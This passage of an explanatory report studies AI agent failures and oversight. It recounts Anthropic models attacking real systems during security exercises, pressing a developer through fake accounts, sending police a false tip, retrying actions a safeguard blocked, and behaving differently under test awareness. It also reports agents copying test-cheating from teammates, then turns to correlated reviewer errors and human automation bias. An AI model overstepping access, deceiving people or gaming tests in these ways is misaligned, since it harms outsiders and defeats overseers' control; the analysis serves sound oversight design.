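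The lower figure has at least two possible explanations. The model had done more searching by then, but it may also have believed that it had found a new way to complete the task, in which case the instruction no longer clearly applied. Quitting a broken task also doesn't show concern for anyone outside it. If an agent's target is still available, the agent has nothing to report as broken, and the option might not help at all.

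Training can make a model more or less likely to give up. Anthropic built early versions of exercises that reward a model only for accepting failure. A legitimate obstacle makes each exercise impossible to complete. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and a second version without them, and it also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and the company released it.

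The company now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a half-trained Mythos 5 scored 5.2 on average, the released version 4.1, and a version trained with a wider range of these exercises 2.8. No published test isolates the effect of the penalty for asking questions. Developers might use such a penalty to train hesitation away because most users are irritated by an assistant that keeps asking, and few ever see the harm that a question prevents.

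### Honest misunderstanding or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been given false information about the internet, and Anthropic considered it arguably reasonable that they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, and the task required attacking a system. The report also noted that the most recent model stopped when it realised its target was real.

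In September Anthropic withdrew much of this, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. It still holds that the models pursued only their assigned task and did not try to hide what they did.

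The replays help judge between the two accounts, because if a false belief explains an action, correcting the belief should change the action. Opus 4.7 fits this reasonably well. It was careless not to ask for permission, but it mostly held back once it learned that it had none. Mythos 5 fits badly, because signs that the internet was real made it mention that possibility far more often but did not make it any less likely to proceed. The July account is not entirely wrong even here, since a flat statement did end the original plan, but the model needed much stronger proof to stop than to continue.

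A replay uses an edited record, which is never quite the same as the original situation, and in the longer replays another Claude model made up the responses of the outside systems. A replay also begins after the model has already misbehaved, so it may exaggerate how often the model would misbehave from a fresh start. AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the effect of the reminder's position, than in any single percentage.

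The company has a clear interest in how people interpret these events, so an outside view would be valuable. It has given METR access to the records and to its staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. In October, METR published a related review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was relatively lightweight by its own description and relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August, so it cannot establish what happened in the four incidents.

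A separate incident makes the lack of concealment less reassuring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a similar exercise. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the exercise, so a false statement about access cannot explain this behaviour.

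### Are newer models better at stopping?

Anthropic simulated the incidents with eight of its models. In an exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In other tasks that a model could not finish without leaving its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

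The first of these results is less of an improvement than it seems. The two newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, which was unusually bad, and somewhat less often than Opus 4.8 (39 per cent of runs). But they did so more often than three older models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 (21 to 27 per cent). On leaving the test environment, the newer models did better than every older model in the comparison.

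Newer models also tended to hold back more often in replays of the real incidents, partly because of how the replay points were selected. The researchers chose points where a particular model had gone wrong, so that model was likely to look worse there than one that had never faced the situation. Opus 5 held back every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. At the point where the internal model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14 per cent of replays and Opus 5 in none.

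These replays also allow a rough comparison of how often models recognise their own errors and those of another model. When asked just after the harmful step in its own record, Mythos 5 acknowledged biased reasoning in about 23 per cent of answers, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledged bias in nearly all of their answers about the same record. But Mythos 5 also acknowledged bias in only about 37 per cent of answers about the internal model's record, so its low rate was not just a matter of defending its own work.

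The newer models may behave better in tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that the AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from test awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in Anthropic's own audits, internal signs of test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 35 per cent of records for Mythos 5.1 and 43 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this makes the models' behaviour better or worse.

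A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well to pass, but Mythos 5 behaved badly because it treated its surroundings as an exercise in which nobody could be hurt. In the simulated exercise, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the environment was fake, which it was. This is little evidence of what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a fake one.

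### How much do they hesitate?

On 9 October 2026 the company disclosed further cases in its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

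The company had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it not to fill in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Other models in the report exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to get data available only for a fee. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

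Momentum probably doesn't explain the false tip, because the job was short. The model did what the task asked and obeyed the listed prohibitions, but overlooked that detectives might read the result. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to an agent pursuing the wrong objective without hesitation.

That description doesn't fit several of the other models. The internal research model deliberated at length, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. Before going ahead, even Mythos 5 considered that it might be about to attack real people. These models produced something like an error signal, but the weakness was in how they responded to it. When the researchers asked the internal model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated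 or by narrowing its plan.

The models also responded differently to being stopped. Anthropic ran a limited number of replays in which an automatic safeguard refused a harmful action and gave the reason. After that, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, and the internal model rarely resumed its attack. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the safeguard also had to block.

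## Do copies, other models and human reviewers make the same errors?

Another run of the same model, a different model or a person could, as a reviewer, still stop an agent that argues away its own doubts. But a review helps only if the reviewer is right in some cases where the agent is wrong, so it matters how often both are wrong in the same cases, as well as how often each is wrong.

### What a majority vote can fix

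Suppose an agent gets 20 per cent of tasks wrong, and the office runs it five times on each task and goes with the majority. If the runs err independently, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

or 5.8 per cent. But if all five runs share one wrong objective on 20 per cent of tasks, and do the rest correctly, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, just like a single run. The middle row of the table shows a mixed case. All the runs fail together on 10 per cent of tasks, and they err independently on the rest, often enough to keep each run's error rate at 20 per cent.

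| How the errors arise | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| Half shared, half independent | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Voting removes only the errors that vary between runs. When some errors are shared and others are independent, voting across five runs already removes most of the independent ones, so another twenty runs add almost nothing. When all the errors are shared, the runs always agree, so the office can't tell from a unanimous vote whether they are right.

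### Separate teams, same failures

Software engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a study published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict. A later analysis found that programmers had sometimes made equivalent mistakes in the hard parts of the problem, and that even unrelated mistakes could cause failures on the same unusual inputs. Voting still made failures rarer on average, so the experiment was stronger evidence against independence than against using backups.

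Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that affects both, such as a bad batch of fuel, both fail about one time in 900. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators.

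Errors by different AI agents can have a common cause in their training, their instructions or the records they read. The office's instruction about invoices is one such cause. If agents from five companies all receive the target of zero old invoices, differences between them help only if some of them question the target.

Making the reviewers work differently can help a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications.

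It then compared pairs of wrong specifications. Pairs written in the same formal language had the same wrong meaning in 25.2 per cent of cases on one set of tasks and 10.1 per cent on another. The figures fell to 21.9 and 5.7 per cent for pairs written in different formal languages.

### Asking the same model again

Running a model again removes only its random errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated random errors from consistent ones in models that estimated unknown quantities. One copy's deviation from the model's usual answer was almost unrelated to another copy's, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average errors of two different models on each question correlated at about 0.65, even on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. On three of the four data sets, combining models barely reduced this shared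 error.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested how well models locate items in images. When a model made a second attempt, it repeated 64 to 83 per cent of its clicking errors. In a small sample of 23 errors by GPT-6.1, comparison with another run of the same model exposed 4, while comparison with a different model exposed 14.

A copy can be more useful if it sees different evidence or answers a different question. Separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the signs that the systems were real, which the original run had explained away. These copies had the same training as the original, but not its long record of pursuing the task.

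### Models from different companies

To measure whether two models share errors, researchers have to allow for agreement by chance, because two very accurate models will usually agree anyway. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 91 per cent of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions rather than the 1 per cent expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a κ of 1 means they always succeed and fail together.

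This measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CAPA, which counts agreement only when models choose the same answer. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Suppose that each question in the example above has four options and that each model gives its chosen answer a probability of 1. CAPA is then 0.52 if the models always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and 0.22 if they always choose different ones.

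Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time.

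Two models are likely to pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain all of the shared error, since removing questions with suspect answers in the estimation study changed it by only about 5 per cent.

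Shared errors distort reviews as well as votes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked stronger models down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong, so it underrated them. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a more accurate Llama model 67 per cent.

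When models make the same errors, many firms can wrongly reject the same applicant. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, although some of them may have been poor candidates.

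### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Later studies of AI panels reach similar conclusions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

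Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions. This estimate is probably too high, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. An error that most people share would have counted as correct.

An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. Voting among the models cannot solve these problems, because none of the models answered them correctly. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, but the pattern resembles a common-cause failure, in which a single weakness makes every backup fail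 at once.

Choosing a reviewer from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two reviewers each accept 10 per cent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, typical of models from the same family in one test, both accept 4.2 per cent. With a correlation of 0.26, typical of models from different families, both accept 3.3 per cent. Halving each reviewer's error rate would help more than using different families, reducing the share both accept to 2.0 per cent even at the higher correlation.

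In the tests, pairs of models from different families jointly accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A different model can still expose many errors, as it did with GPT-6.1's clicks, but a developer has to measure how often the two models fail together because it can't be inferred from their families.

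Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Checking whether an agent's account of its work makes sense has the same weakness, because an agent with a wrong objective can describe its work without contradicting itself.

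### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also lose their independence by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. The agents were given coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are faulty, so an agent can pass only by cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault.

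Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. The table shows results from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
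| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

Agents still learned cheats that the AI reviewer had caught. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the file, and a third of the agents that read it went on to cheat.

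Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label had such a large effect. The other explanation is that, after every correct solution had failed, the file showed agents there was a way to pass. Both probably contribute, since many agents copied cheats that the file marked as rejected. Permission mattered even without an example to copy. When agents working alone were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

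The effect also carried over to new problems in the same conversation. Agents cheated on 70 per cent of them if they had seen a cheat accepted, and on 32 per cent if they had not. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39 against 32 per cent), which is more evidence that a new session can remove a bad influence.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

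Models also differ in how they respond to an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw one in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often chains of cheating begin in ordinary work.

### How people lose their independence

People influence one another in similar ways. In Solomon Asch's 1950s psychology experiments, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several others, who were secretly working with Asch, agree on an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Warnings had a comparable effect on Vaid's agents. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12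 after one warning and 2 after two.

People's answers can converge even when they feel no pressure to agree. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions with numerical answers and let some of them see other people's estimates. The estimates moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, so the increased agreement was misleading as evidence of accuracy. The students also became more confident.

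Reviewers who never speak to each other can also share an error if they rely on the same faulty information. Two nurses who check a dose against the same wrong prescription will both approve it. For the same reason, a fresh crew member in a control room is most useful before hearing the others' explanation of what has gone wrong.

### Do people and AI miss the same things?

One argument for AI reviewers is that their errors differ from people's. In an early study, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image-recognition networks pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Error consistency was about 0.33 between two people and 0.71 between two differently designed networks, but only about 0.07 between a person and a network.

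Newer models share more errors with people, at least on some tasks. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people and 20 models questions about pictures. The closest models' agreement with the majority of people was about 0.4. One person's agreement with the majority of the others was 0.63 when people read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, so even the closest models erred less like people than people did like each other. The rise from 0.07 to 0.4 does not measure progress, because the tasks differ and a majority is more predictable than one person.

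People and models could each have corrected some of the other's errors. Every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong under the same unhurried conditions. For the stronger models, these questions were often about small details in large images, which people could not enlarge. Individual models missed up to 353 questions that most people got right.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, people and models also struggled with different kinds of questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Reading text in images was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Models did no better on questions that all four human testers answered correctly than on questions that one tester missed. A reviewer attributed 244 of the testers' 248 wrong answers to their own mistakes rather than to faulty questions.

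In memory tests, people and models can fail on the same trial in different ways. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that when models under one set-up recalled a string of digits wrongly, their answer had the right length 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people. The models often changed one or two digits in the middle, which people seldom did.

Human and model errors look more alike in verbal reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday problem could make it easier or harder for people and models alike. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that, on 56 tasks where both people and models had made errors, the models' mix of error types resembled the human one. This is plausible, since language models learn from what people write. An AI reviewer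 may therefore add more to a human's review when it checks a long list of numbers than when it judges whether an argument is convincing.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for using AI reviewers in laboratory safety. Radpour calculates that if a researcher notices 80 per cent of hazards and an AI system notices 70 per cent, together they will miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). If the researcher is tired and notices only half the hazards, adding the AI system would reduce missed hazards from 50 to 15 per cent.

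These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, the share missed by both would be 13 per cent instead of 6, according to the formula from Gorbett and colleagues. The researcher alone would miss 20 per cent, so the argument still holds, but less strongly. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to AI.

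The argument is strongest for slips and lapses, because an AI reviewer does not get tired. It could compare every payment with the bank record and find the £1,580 that should have been £1,850. But these studies measured errors on questions with known answers, and a wrong objective changes what the reviewer counts as the right answer. A manager and an AI reviewer who both check only the number of old invoices will approve the forty redated ones, even if they would never misread the same picture.

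## Designing checks for each kind of error

Any check based on the count would miss the forty redated invoices, no matter how many people or models carried it out, but checking the bank account would reveal them. The office therefore has to decide which error it wants to catch before it chooses a check. The table matches the errors in the invoice example with suitable checks.

| Error | In the invoice office | Checks that suit it | How the checks fail |
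|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The clerk types £1,580 for £1,850 | Rest; a confirmation that displays both amounts; software that rejects a mismatch | People confirm from habit |
| Lapse | The clerk forgets the second reminder | Checklists; automatic reminders; fewer interruptions | People tick items they have not done |
| Mistake | The clerk grants a withdrawn discount | An up-to-date list of discounts; a colleague who knows the rules | The colleague relies on the same old rule |
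| Erratic AI error | The agent redates invoices on one run and writes letters on the next | Repeated runs on a copy of the accounts; tests with known answers | Rare errors do not appear in a few runs |
| Wrong-objective error | The agent redates all forty invoices | Checks that do not use the count | The new measure becomes a target too |

### Slips, lapses and erratic errors

A checklist helps with lapses because if the clerk forgets to send a reminder, its box stays empty. Checklists take little effort to use, but people start to tick boxes automatically if the list is long or most items never matter.

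The evidence for rest is stronger. Rest protects against some mistakes as well as slips, as the trial with the Boston interns showed, but it takes up staff hours. Rotation suits watching for rare events, which Mackworth's volunteers soon began to miss, but the new person has to catch up at each handover.

A request for confirmation works only if it gives people something to compare with what they meant to do. "Record £1,580 against an invoice for £1,850?" may stop the clerk, while "Are you sure?" probably won't. Neither question would stop the clerk from granting the withdrawn discount, because the clerk meant to grant it.

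The office can look for erratic AI errors by running the agent many times on a copy of its accounts and comparing the results. If the agent redates invoices in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2 per cent, ten runs would have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and the office would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Tests with known answers find some errors sooner. The office could add a customer who has already paid, or one with an agreed extension, and see whether the agent sends a demand anyway. Building a realistic copy takes work, and comparing runs won't reveal an error that occurs in all of them.

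### Before the agent starts

A check for a wrong-objective error should not rely on the objective. The easiest one is to have someone who knows the accounts ask, before work begins, how the number of old invoices could reach zero without any customer paying. The agent could redate the invoices, write off the debts, move them to another ledger or change the report that counts them. The office can then forbid these methods or, better, change the instruction so that the target is the amount of money collected.

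*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers who supervise coding agents, found that some begin their oversight while configuring the agent and planning the work. Starting early makes sense because, in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically entered about 18 per cent of the way through, long before anyone could see its effects. Fixing the terms of the task at the start was one of the controls that could have caught many of these faults.

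People also seem to examine plans more closely than single steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Some of the gap probably exists because plans involve more matters of taste and most single actions are safe.

The office should also check that the target is achievable. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each security exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it. If three of the forty customers are bankrupt, no honest method will bring the count to zero, and the instruction makes the agent more likely to alter the ledger.

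The list takes perhaps an hour, but it includes only what people can imagine. Wiener's checkers programs won with tactics nobody had foreseen, and Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed every listed prohibition when it sent the police a false tip. The list should therefore come with a statement of the purpose, which the agent can use to decide what to do in cases the list omits.

### An outcome that nobody scores

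The office can also measure something that the agent's instruction doesn't mention, such as money received from customers whose invoices were overdue. If the debts average £900, fifteen genuine payments would lower the number of overdue invoices by fifteen and bring in £13,500, while redating lowers it by forty and brings in nothing. The office could compare the drop in overdue invoices with the money received every week, and should take the receipts from the bank's statement, which the agent can't edit.

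This check is slow because a customer who agrees to pay may take a month to do so, and until then an honest agent and one that changes invoice dates have the same receipts. A quicker sign would be the number of invoices whose dates have changed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks at performance over days or weeks to prevent later harm. One reissued invoice may be a routine correction, but forty in a week are hard to explain that way.

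The second measure can also become a target, as the share of funded accounts did at Wells Fargo. The office would make the same mistake if it rewarded the agent for receipts, or kept adjusting the agent's instructions until the receipts looked right. It could limit the problem by checking a few outcomes it has not announced, such as whether a sample of customers recognise the new invoices.

### Checks while the agent works

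Some steps should wait for a person's approval because nobody can fully reverse them. Once a customer has received an invoice with a new due date, the office cannot easily insist on the old one. The agent could read accounts and draft letters freely, but the accounting software would block it from cancelling, redating or writing off an invoice until the manager agreed. The restriction belongs in the software because an agent may work around a rule that exists only in its instructions.

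Backups often can't replace these checks. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

Approval takes time, and it fails when the approver can't see the pattern across requests. A manager who sees "Reissue invoice 2217 for £640 with today's date?" may reasonably agree to forty such requests, one at a time. A single request that listed all forty changes, with the money received beside each, would be much easier to refuse.

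The office can also repeat each limit close to the action it concerns. Whenever the agent opens a date field, the software could add, "Do not change a date to make a debt look newer." A reminder stopped Mythos 5 far more often when it came immediately before the next action. Anthropic also advises testers to phrase a limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the surroundings ("You do not have internet access"). A claim may be false, as it was when a configuration error left the internet accessible during security tests, and the agent then has to work out what else in its instructions is wrong. Reminders are easy to add, but they cover only actions that somebody thought to forbid, so an agent told not to change dates might issue credit notes instead.

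The agent also needs a way to stop without a penalty. The office could accept "I cannot reduce the count further without payments from customers" as a valid result and record it separately from failure. This kind of exit greatly reduced cheating by some models on impossible tasks. An agent may use it to give up on a job that is merely hard, so the office should ask for a reason each time and check a few. The exit doesn't help if the agent counts its work as a success, as the redating agent might. It also stops being useful if the office replaces every agent that uses it with one that never does.

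### A reviewer who starts from the evidence

A reviewer who has not followed the job can read the evidence afterwards, or just before an important step. Wang and colleagues estimate that controls including this kind of independent review could have reached most of the failures in their sample. The evidence against the error was usually already in the record. But the reviewer needs the power to act. In 31 per cent of the runs something flagged a problem, but none of the responses removed the error.

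For the invoices, the reviewer could be another AI model that receives the manager's purpose, the ledger before and after the agent's changes, and the bank statement. It should not start from the agent's summary, because a monitor that reads a model's own reasoning can be misled by it.

The second model costs money to run, and it lacks information about the job. If the manager had approved a new date for one customer by telephone, the model would raise a false alarm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar trade-off in an automated check that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Leaving these out improved the check's performance in the company's tests, but if an agent cancels a particular job, the check can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

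A narrow assignment can also cause a reviewer to miss errors. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model given a specific task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise have reported. A reviewer told to verify the amounts on forty invoices might confirm them all and not mention any wrong dates.

### The limits of human reviewers

Most of these checks end with a person reading something and making a decision. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, makes this a weaker safeguard than it appears. Doctors, for example, sometimes defer to automated advice even when it is wrong.

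In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators rather than solve them. Designers commonly automate the routine work and leave people responsible for abnormal conditions. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her article, quotes her conclusion from Mackworth's research that even highly motivated people can't watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. People are therefore badly suited to monitoring for unlikely faults.

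Taking over is difficult too. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in suddenly has no time for this. Operators also lose skills they no longer use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and sums it up as "Oversight degrades the overseer". If the agent has chased all the debts for a year, the clerk may no longer know what a normal ledger looks like.

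*Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users of such agents. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

#### Students and an AI-written report

Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, randomly assigned 744 Chinese undergraduates to four groups and had them write four reports. In the first group, an AI model wrote the draft and the students evaluated and revised it. In the second, the model evaluated the students' drafts. In the third, the model revised the students' drafts and the students accepted or rejected each change. The fourth group worked without AI.

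Afterwards, 639 students searched a report written by AI for 12 planted errors, including invented citations and conclusions that contradicted the data. An error counted as caught only if the student explained what was wrong. On average they caught 54 per cent. This figure is not a general rate for human reviewers, because the researchers had used a pilot to adjust the errors to be neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find.

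Students who had evaluated whole drafts caught 61 per cent of the errors, while those who had accepted or rejected individual changes caught 51 per cent, the same as students who had not used AI. Approving changes one at a time apparently gave them little practice in finding problems with the whole draft. This is a concern for any workplace where people oversee an agent mainly by approving its individual steps.

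Students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many errors they caught. Making one group responsible for evaluating the drafts wasn't enough either, since in 28 per cent of their requests to the model, those students asked it to make the judgement for them. Students who tended to leave judgements to AI caught fewer errors.

#### Programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to oversee an agent on six short programming tasks each. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects for which there were results (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the solution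 at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. In 23 of the 65, the check was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 cases, participants tested a risk related to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. They overlooked the evidence in five cases, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in another four.

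Generic checks can miss errors. In one task, code that was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Checking the invoices against the bank statement is similar, because it also tests whether the work achieved its purpose.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

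An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of the effect is very uncertain because only six people were in the second situation and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

#### Approving one command at a time

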